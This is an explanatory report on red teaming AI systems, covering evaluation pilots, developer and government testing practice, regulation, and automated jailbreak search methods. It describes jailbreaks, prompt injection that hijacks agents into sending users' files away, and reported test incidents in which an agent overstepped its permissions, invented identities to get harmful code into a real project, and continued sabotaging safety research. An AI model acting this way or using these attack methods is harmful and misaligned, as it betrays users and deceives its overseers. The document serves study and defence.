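# Red teaming AI systems with people and software, and whether to publish the methods

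## What is AI red teaming, and what is it looking for?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model, or a product built on one, to find failures that its developer can fix or weigh before release. The attackers act with the owner's consent or in the public interest. They may be the developer's staff, hired specialists, volunteers or computer programs, and they mostly work by sending inputs meant to make the system misbehave.

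In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this out on harmless subjects. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. In one scenario, testers had to get a chatbot to reveal the plot of a television series that it was supposed to discuss without spoilers. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, as NIST (2025) explained in its instructions.

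A tester opens a chat with the application and tries to get it to reveal a show's ending, changing approach if the first attempt fails. Afterwards the tester records on a form how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, how much effort the successes took, and whether it was obvious when an attack had succeeded. Annotators then assess the transcript. According to slides from NIST, they first decide whether the application broke its rule, and that verdict is recorded as the finding. The application also fails if it withholds harmless information, such as which other shows an actor has appeared in.

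The chatbot here is the *target*, the model or product under attack. A *safeguard* is whatever should have kept the ending out of the reply, such as training that makes a model refuse or a filter on its inputs and outputs. The annotators are the *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judging can be hard even when theTV plots, recipes and travel directions being tested are everyday subjects, as they were in this pilot. Four annotators made 964 risk judgements across all its scenarios and types of test. They recorded a violation in 185, recorded none in 445 and could not tell in 111. The rest needed no decision because of the annotators' answer to an earlier question.

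### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The American research organisation RAND used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, where red meant the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. The military sense later widened to include challenging your own side's assumptions, which may involve no simulated attack. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red team units, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge assumptions in this way.

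Computer security adopted the attacking part of red teaming. The US National Security Agency had red teams assessing classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired experts did much the same work. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, adds two developments to this history. First, companies that had tended to threaten hackers rather than thank them began hiring them as employees and contractors, and by the early 2010s firms such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders for reporting flaws under bug bounty programmes. Second, social media platforms learned that harassment and disinformation could do damage without any fault in the code, and they enlisted users to flag such content. People who test language models took up both practices, which partly explains why one exercise may look for both leaked passwords and racist jokes.

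Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a military or security background. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a public event for red teaming language models. That October a US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...".

The systems that red teams attack have changed more than the unchanged name suggests. A conventional software bug tends to come from one isolated mistake. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an engineer can reproduce such a bug and often remove it with a small code change. A language model's output is partly random, so the same attack may fail once and succeed on the next try. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect in *Strengthening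 AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. It tested five attacks, each directing a model towards a different unwanted task. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25 attempts per attack. A tester who has seen a failure of this kind once, or never, therefore knows little about how often it occurs.

Repair is different too, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying the small alterations that make an image classifier misread a picture, with little progress in making classifiers robust. Sinha and colleagues add that ordinary computing has such cases too. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and neither does the insecure protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks.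 Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and layering defences. AI therefore differs from conventional software in degree, because flaws with no general fix are the norm in AI models rather than the exception.

### What testers look for

The most familiar target of red teaming is dangerous instructions. Feffer and colleagues observe that asking for bomb-making directions has become a default test question, although anyone can find related information on Wikipedia. Developers say their models should not answer it, so an answer proves that a safeguard is brittle, but it doesn't show whether anyone is in more danger as a result.

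Finding biased and abusive text calls for different testers, because what offends people depends on place and language. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a bias challenge covering nine countries and languages. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* as one of the largest public exercises that outside parties had organised by then. Red teams also look for leaked data, including personal details, passages of training data that a model reproduces, and confidential material that an application can read but should not repeat.

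In AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a command line, red teamers look for actions that the user never authorised. In tests, CAISI frequently got an agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and to email a suspect link to everyone the user was due to meet.

Testers have not spread their effort evenly over these failures. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by whether people broadly agree that the outputs being tested for are harmful. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with outputs whose harm is disputed, such as hate speech or violent images, and 19 dealt only with outputs they considered unacceptable anywhere, such as private data or code for phishing. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. They conclude that too much work goes into the disputed kind. The count is informative,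 but the conclusion is less secure. They classify bomb-making instructions as "disputed", which many developers would not accept, and disagreement over where hate speech begins seems a better reason to define it before testing than to test for it less.

These harms come about in different ways. In malicious use, the user wants the harmful output and needs a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the user doesn't need a new one for each request.

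The user is usually the victim of *prompt injection*. An attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. According to CAISI, this works because current agents combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single input. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any manipulative content in a model's input, and CAISI calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection. From here on, "prompt injection" means the hidden kind.

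AI systems can also harm ordinary users when no one is attacking them. For example, someone with a nut allergy who asks for a recipe may be given one that contains nuts. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," a practitioner told Singh and colleagues. This is hard because people trained to attack look for unusual inputs, while these failures come from common ones. NIST looked for them through separate "field testing", in which people used the applications for everyday purposes. Overly strict safeguards also fail ordinary users. Lin and colleagues use "overkill" for a model's refusal of an innocent question that contains an alarming word, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process.

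### Counting a success

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*. In the form that Lin and colleagues give, a tester sends n adversarial inputs Q₁ to Qₙ, and the judge scores each one I(Q) = 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. Then

ASR = (I(Q₁) + I(Q₂) + … + I(Qₙ)) / n

The main difficulty in measuring how often attacks succeed is deciding which replies count as successes. Some researchers use a program that searches for stock apologies and counts any reply without one as a success, so a nonsensical reply can count as a jailbreak. Others ask a second language model to judge the reply. Two teams can therefore test the same model with the same inputs and publish different success rates.

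An agent's first reply, whether it cooperates or refuses, doesn't settle whether an attack succeeded. *GreyZone* (2026), which evaluates whole applications over complete attack episodes, reports two case studies that show this. In one, the attacking software used the target's feedback to refine its request but never obtained the credential it was after. In the other, the target rejected the opening request, but the protected information got out later. *GreyZone* concludes that a judge should keep a record of the steps and check the outcome against a criterion set in advance, such as whether the protected value appeared where the attacker could see it. Two cases are too few to rank one testing service against another.

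An attack success rate is also close to meaningless unless it specifies whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. CAISI analysed a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. In a contest of that size, attackers can succeed at least once in a large share of scenarios even if only a small share of their attempts work.

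### The same model under different tests

A tester may attack a model on its own or the whole product built around it, including its filters, tools, stored data and permissions. Results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Sinha and colleagues note that components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they surround them with the right controls. The product's output filter may block a jailbreak that works on the model alone. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still be part of an application in which any email it reads can trigger a payment. Attackers target the weakest point, whether it is in the model or in the software around it.

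Testers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With *white-box* access, they can inspect its internals, such as its architecture, its parameters (the numbers set by training) and perhaps its training data. With *black-box* access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would. Feffer and colleagues found black-box access more common, though some developers gave experts a version without safeguards. The choice reflects a guess about how much access an attacker will have. If anyone can download a model's parameters, white-box testing is more realistic because attackers can inspect them too. The developer also cannot recall the downloaded copies if someone finds a flaw.

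Results differ most depending on whether the attacker adapts. A benchmark is a fixed list of inputs, the same for every model. An adaptive attacker reads the replies and changes course, within a query budget that limits how many times they may try the target. In the experiments already mentioned, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces and services in which agents meet hidden instructions. The strongest ready-made attack hijacked an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for that model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for. That model dates from October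 2024, so the 81% figure doesn't show how vulnerable current models are. The gap between the two figures still matters, because it shows that the 11% measured only resistance to attacks already in circulation.

A fixed list of prompts can make a system look worse than human red teamers do. On NIST's ten-point scale for rule-breaking, where higher is worse, one meal-planning application scored 5.33 against fixed prompts and 4.24 against human red teamers. The comparison is weak because the fixed list had only eight prompts, but several of them asked about diets and allergies, where a meal planner is likely to make mistakes.

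### One name, several activities

Organisations use "red teaming" for work with quite different aims. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises from the early years of chatbots and found crowdworkers who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, experts who worked for months, and some sessions that explored what a model could do without trying to attack it. At a security conference in October 2024, Kennedy and colleagues had red teamers attack office software and, as a second aim, judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful framework for doing so. In July 2026 the research organisation NORC published its *THIA Red-Teaming Summary*, on a health information assistant for people who care for older adults. The testers were five NORC staff, some of them non-technical. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) instead reviews the use of AI to carry out attacks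 in security exercises, which is also called red teaming.

People use the term loosely, and they disagree about what it should cover. Practitioners who came from military or security work often say that typing prompts at a chatbot is not red teaming. One told Singh and colleagues that his job was to tell an organisation it needed a risk assessment, and had never been to attack models. Majumdar and colleagues want the work to begin before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI in the first place. Sinha and colleagues would instead treat AI red teaming as a branch of security red teaming, with formal rules of engagement and realistic adversaries. Others disagree with them, and think AI systems are so unlike software that they need their own disclosure centres and bounty programmes. Feffer and colleagues doubt that the term is precise enough to use in regulation, and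 say that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk is close to "security theater".

From here on, this report uses "red teaming" to mean an exercise in which people or software attack a particular model or product and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. This excludes reviews of a company's planning, fixed benchmarks, and the use of AI to break into ordinary networks, even if their organisers call them red teaming. The critics of prompting are right that no prompt will reveal a bad decision to deploy, but if the term covered every kind of critical thinking about AI, nobody could tell whether an exercise had worked.

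## How does an organisation run a red-teaming exercise?

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to attack its major models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into four steps. The company chooses the testers, decides which version of the model they will attack, gives them instructions and an interface, and then sorts their findings and builds tests from them. Someone also has to decide which harms matter before the exercise starts, and whether to release the model after it ends.

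One example is GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. Testers noticed that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, unprompted. OpenAI then had to work out whether this broke a rule, how to prevent it, and how to check that the fix worked.

### Choosing the harms and the testers

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas of harm to test, because they have seen the early test results and know which new abilities to expect. They also consider where earlier models broke the company's rules and how people are likely to use the new one. Security engineers call this threat modelling. For each area, Ahmad and colleagues want an answer to "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Outside testers can then widen the list or make it more specific.

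Different harms need different tests. In cybersecurity, OpenAI asks whether the model makes an attack quicker, cheaper or less dependent on expertise, so the testers need to know what attackers can already do without it. For violence and self-harm, it asks whether the model refuses to give answers that support them, which a tester can often check by reading the reply. If a good benchmark already exists, the company may not need human testers. Ahmad and colleagues find outside testers most valuable when a model can do something new and nobody yet knows what a benchmark should measure.

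An organisation chooses testers according to the harms it wants to examine. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people with experience of misleading images and bias. Testers' language, location, age, gender and education may matter as well as their profession. They may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that, as the company prepared its o1 models, outside testers tried to jailbreak them and examined how they handled questions about planning attacks, natural science and AI research.

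Ahmad and colleagues give independence as one reason for using outside testers, since a company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest. These testers are only partly independent, because OpenAI still picks them, sets the priorities and decides what counts as a violation. It also keeps some work for internal teams, for instance where outside access would raise legal problems or expose trade secrets.

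Outside testing is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. It can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read or view harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues consider this a particular concern for people from marginalised groups, and they call for fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Testers also often have research or business interests of their own, so early access to a model can give them a head start on their rivals.

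### Choosing the version and its safeguards

A developer can give testers a model before it has any safeguards, which helps the developer learn early what the model can do. But this version is awkward to use, and testers may miss abilities that appear only after further training. They also can't find out whether the planned safeguards will work. At the other extreme, testers can attack the released product with its filters, monitoring and account bans all in place. The results then reflect what users actually face, but users are already exposed to any flaws the testers find.

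Most testing before release happens between the two. Testers can attack a model's refusals alone if they have a version that has been trained to refuse harmful requests but has no filters. Once the developer adds filters, testers can attack the refusals and filters together, although the monitoring that catches repeat offenders may still be missing. Findings can also go out of date if the developer changes the model before anyone acts on them.

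An organisation can give its testers several versions of the model. GPT-4o's testers worked on snapshots from different stages of its training and safeguards between early March and late June 2024, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The model launched on 13 May, so red teaming continued for several weeks afterwards.

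Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on one model. Fable is the general release and has tighter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users. Outside evaluators may get a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. They can use the version without the training to find out what the model is able to do, and the version with it to test how well the training holds up.

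### Instructions, interface and records

The organisation gives testers written instructions covering what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks to concentrate on and how to report findings. OpenAI keeps these instructions open-ended when it is looking for unknown problems. When it already has a particular attacker in mind, it may specify the subjects to test and the format for results.

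The interface affects what testers are likely to find. Testers can send large numbers of inputs automatically through a programming interface. The ordinary product is slower to test but closer to what customers will use. OpenAI has built platforms that show several of a model's answers side by side, with set questions for the tester to answer. These platforms produce tidier data, but Ahmad and colleagues think an ordinary chat window encourages more exploration.

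Tests of agents also need containment, because a model with tools can do damage during the test. Testers who remove safeguards to see what a model can do also remove some of the protection against harm outside the test. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI chose these settings deliberately and said they didn't reflect commercial use. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19. In one case an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world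 harm. Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment.

For each finding, a tester usually records the input and the model's output, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm and a risk rating. Ahmad and colleagues also want notes on how the tester chose the rating. A rating of "high" with no explanation is hard for someone else to check, especially if the failure took twenty messages and three tools to produce. These records are hazardous because they may contain a working jailbreak that few people know about, so OpenAI limits who can see them.

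### Judging what the testers found

After the testing, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the output broke it. Where no policy applies, they must write one or decide how the model should behave. The imitated voice raised concerns about fraud and impersonation. It was also a defect, because the assistant was supposed to use only preset voices. OpenAI counted any departure from the preset voice as a failure, whether or not anyone could have used it to deceive.

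Judging gets harder when the testers and the developer ask different questions about the same transcripts. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required the model to reproduce an attack on a publicly documented software flaw. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts. In one of the 11, the model had found a flaw and patched it, which the company's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that the policy allows individually, and had never shown the model the target or the overall aim. Four of those ten sessions produced a working attack, but a second, less capable model supplied the decisive parts. Anthropic reports that the testers got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal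 jailbreak.

That summary may be accurate and still not tell a defender how much Fable 5.1 added, which matters because a real attacker can also use two models. Anthropic says it expects less capable models to do about as well unaided, and running the second model alone on the same four tasks would test this directly. It also matters that the company whose safeguards were under attack decided which of its contractor's reports to count, although it published enough detail for readers to see how it got from 11 to none.

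Ahmad and colleagues expect judging models' answers to become harder as models improve. Someone assessing an answer to an advanced biology question must know enough biology to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake, and fewer people can do this as the questions get harder.

### From findings to repeatable tests and a release

Human exercises are slow to repeat, so OpenAI tries to turn their findings into automated tests that it can run on later models. Its fullest example is DALL-E 3, where testers found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took their prompts for some of these subjects and had GPT-4 write more like them. In DALL-E 3, a language model processes the user's request before the image generator does, so the new test used GPT-4 to check whether that language model had refused a forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

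This turns a few human discoveries into a much larger set of prompts. But because GPT-4 wrote variations on what the testers had already found, the larger set would probably still miss any kind of failure that none of them had thought of. Using the same model to write the prompts and judge the results adds a risk that it will overlook the same failures in both jobs.

Some findings lead to other kinds of tests. When testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, OpenAI studied whether one copy of the model could encrypt or compress a message for another to read. For GPT-4o, the company built safeguards and tests to detect departures from the preset voice. The testers' recordings covered a range of voices and accents, which also helped OpenAI check whether the model performed and refused requests consistently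 for different speakers.

Fixing a flaw before release is sometimes straightforward. Red teamers got past DALL-E's block on sexually explicit images with what Ahmad and colleagues call "visual synonyms", and OpenAI strengthened the block before deploying the system. After a fix, the developer needs to run a second test that is comparable with the first. Anthropic runs an internal test in which an attacker model gets 400 calls to a safeguarded model. Before releasing Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks, added seven and changed the program that checks for cheating. It then reran the whole test on three older models, so that a difference in scores would not simply come from the changes to the test.

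Even a good retest covers only the version tested. Products often change after release, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that earlier findings may then understate a risk or no longer apply.

It is less clear how developers use the findings to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's four steps end with the new tests, and Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can find a flaw, judge it tolerable and launch. Anthropic says that input from outside evaluators contributes to its decision to launch, but Anthropic still makes that decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red teaming in cybersecurity and biology, as well as feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Those partners commented on real uses, which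 may reveal failures that a red team would not think to provoke.

### Testing by outside bodies before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes tests by AISI and by hired firms, which attacked the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts so specific to that task that Anthropic doubts they would work on others. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours on manual attacks and completed no tasks.

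AISI tested what the model could do for an attacker, not how well its safeguards worked. It received early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and ran them on three simulated computer networks. In each one, the model had to get from a starting point to a goal such as stealing data. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 reached the goal in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly secured business networks once it was inside, but cautioned that its simulations had no active defenders.

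In a second set of tests, AISI checked whether Opus 5, working as a research assistant, would sabotage AI safety research. AISI ran the model without external filters and could read its full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When AISI gave the model the start of a run in which sabotage was already under way, it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases. But the model could tell the tests from real use when asked to, and AISI said it could not be confident that the model would behave as well in real use.

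AISI gave its findings to Anthropic, which published them word for word with the institute's own caveats, but the public sees the hired firms' findings mostly in Anthropic's summary.

Outside testers often have little time to test a model. Miclchen has compiled a list of the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so the figures are only a guide. The list also omits models for which nobody published a duration. The testers on it include government institutes, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own.

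| Model | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testers can spend only part of these periods attacking the model. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had early copies of Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment. It expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments.

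A developer can also withhold a model from testers altogether. Ticong reports that in 2025 AISI had systems from several stages of development, along with data from Anthropic's filters, and that its findings led Anthropic to change its defences. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, and the company had not said why. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, but by 25 September there were reports that it would not get new models from either company (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI can still test a model after launch, but by then users are exposed to any flaws it finds.

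### What the law asks

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines say that providers must assess systemic risk under the article "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", so one round of red teaming before launch isn't enough.

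A Code of Practice, which developers can sign, gives more detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might follow it. The developer would always assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. It would run a full assessment before putting a model on the market and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions. After release, it would give independent evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualified as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. METR warns that its draft may not fully comply with the Code, so these terms are one reading of it.

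In an appendix that Miclchen quotes, the Code also says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Most of the periods in the table are much shorter. This suggests that three working days is far less than the Code's drafters had in mind. It doesn't prove a breach, because the appendix says "most" and a developer's own staff may have tested for longer than its outside evaluators did.

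California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, applies to large developers. The passage that METR quotes requires a developer to describe its approach in a framework, including how it incorporates national and international standards, but leaves it much choice over how to test. The law may still affect practice. Anthropic engages outside evaluators under a compliance framework that it wrote to meet both the Californian law and the European Code.

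Federal testing is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not see what the tests involved.

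In September six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. The auditors check that the companies' controls work, but they need not attack a model to do so.

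The US government's own testers are also short of money and publish less than they used to. CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office.

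A bill introduced on 10 November, the American AI Security Act, would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and share the results of their own safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without them if the government missed its deadline.

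## How does software search for prompts that make a model fail?

In a week, a tester can try far more attacks on a model if software writes them and grades the replies. Most automated red teaming runs in a loop. The software proposes an attack, runs it on the target model and scores the reply. It then uses the attacks that look promising to propose another, and repeats until it reaches its query limit.

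*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version built at DeepMind. The team looked for offensive replies from a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the *attacker model*, a language model that writes or improves attacks. Given a one-line instruction, it wrote half a million questions that might open a conversation. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller model estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. It flagged 3.7% of the replies, which gave the team 18,444 failures without anyone writing a question.

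At this stage the software was generating attacks but not yet searching, because no question depended on how earlier ones had done. Perez and colleagues used earlier results to shape new questions in three ways. They put successful questions into the attacker's instructions as examples, trained the attacker to imitate successful questions, and used reinforcement learning, which gives the attacker a numerical reward for each question and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring questions become more likely. Reinforcement learning had the largest effect, and one version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But that version mostly repeated one line of questioning that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

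Later methods have kept the loop. They differ mainly in how they come up with the next attack and in what the score rewards.

### Where the next attack comes from

The method that takes the least effort is to reuse known attacks. The software applies each attack in a library to a list of harmful requests and counts how many succeed. This is a sensible way to check that an old weakness is still fixed after an update, but it is a poor measure of a model's resistance because the software doesn't adapt when the model refuses. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replayed an expert-written jailbreak on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. It worked for 91% of the requests on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and 14% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The low figure might mean that Claude was robust, or only that its developer had already trained it against similar attacks. The second explanation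 is hard to dismiss, because CAISI's tailored attacks did much better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than ready-made ones.

In a widely used method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model reads the target's reply and, if the target refused, rewrites the prompt and tries again. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, PAIR used about 25 model calls per request and succeeded on 60% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B and 4% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The expert's single prompt did better on both models, succeeding on 63% and 14% of requests, so adapting to replies is no advantage if the attacker model writes weak prompts.

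Attacker models also tend to stay close to the examples they start from. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) removed the examples. It gave the attacker a description of a person and had it write a harmful request from that person's point of view. The researchers then ran a first batch of prompts on six small models, scored each prompt by how many models answered unsafely, and trained a "verifier" to predict that score from the prompt alone. The next round took much less computation because the attacker could write prompts in bulk and the verifier could score them without running the target models. Low-scoring prompts went back for rewriting.

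The 820 prompts with the highest predicted score drew unsafe replies from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time, although neither model was among the six. Because these prompts were heavily filtered, the rates don't show how often the attacker succeeds when it writes a prompt. The experiments also relied on a single judge, Llama Guard 2, so the filter would also have kept prompts whose safe replies Llama Guard 2 consistently mislabeled as unsafe.

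PAIR leaves the attacker model unchanged, so each new request starts from scratch. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker, which can then use what it has learned on new requests. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, became better at attacks after such training, even for kinds of harmful goals it had not been trained on.

Evolutionary search repeatedly mutates prompts and selects which ones to keep. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with prompts for six categories of failure, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. Their software made variants by changing a prompt's words, sentence structure or context. It kept a variant if it scored higher than before or differed enough from the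 prompts already in the collection, then used the variants it kept to make the next round.

### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

If a search rewards only success, it does best by repeating variations of an attack that already works. When one attack works nine times out of ten, a slightly reworded copy will score about the same, while an untested idea will probably score nothing. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each success makes similar attacks more likely and leaves the attacker fewer chances to find different ones.

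A thousand versions of one attack are of limited use to a developer, because one fix may stop them all and leave other flaws undiscovered. Perez and colleagues tried to keep the attacks varied by penalizing the attacking model more the further it drifted from its original way of writing. Reducing the penalty drew offensive replies more often but made the attacks less varied.

A more direct remedy is to reward variety itself. In its simplest form the score for an attack is

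R = S + wD

where S is how successful the attack was, D is how much it differs from earlier attacks, and w is a weight that the tester chooses. To get D, software usually turns each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measures the distance to the nearest earlier attack.

A near-duplicate of a known attack might have S = 0.9 and D = 0.1, while a new attack might have S = 0.6 and D = 0.7. At w = 0, only success counts, so the near-duplicate scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. At w = 1, the new attack scores higher, 1.3 to 1.0. Both score 0.95 at w = 0.5, and the new attack ranks first for any larger w.

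A tester can also set w too high. A harmless question unlike anything tried before has S = 0 and D = 1, so its score is w. At w = 2, it scores 2.0, the same as the new attack. Above that, the search scores highest by producing original questions that don't make the model fail.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by multiplying the terms, which they found worked best for making the attacker pursue every aim at once. In the example, the near-duplicate would score 0.09, the new attack 0.42 and the harmless question 0.

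One method has two stages. First, a language model produces a long and varied list of goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging the target model's reply. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to reach those goals. The attacker writes a series of attacks for each goal, and after the first, its reward depends partly on how much each new attack differs from the earlier ones.

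Comparing whole embeddings would count attacks on different subjects as different even if they used the same trick. Beutel and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each embedding that encoded the goal and compared what was left, which they treated as the attack's style. They tested several versions of their method against GPT-4 Turbo, and also tested a method from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) that penalises attacks resembling earlier ones. The success rate is the share of attacks whose replies OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as unsafe.

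| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attack at a time | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, series of attacks, reward for new styles | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

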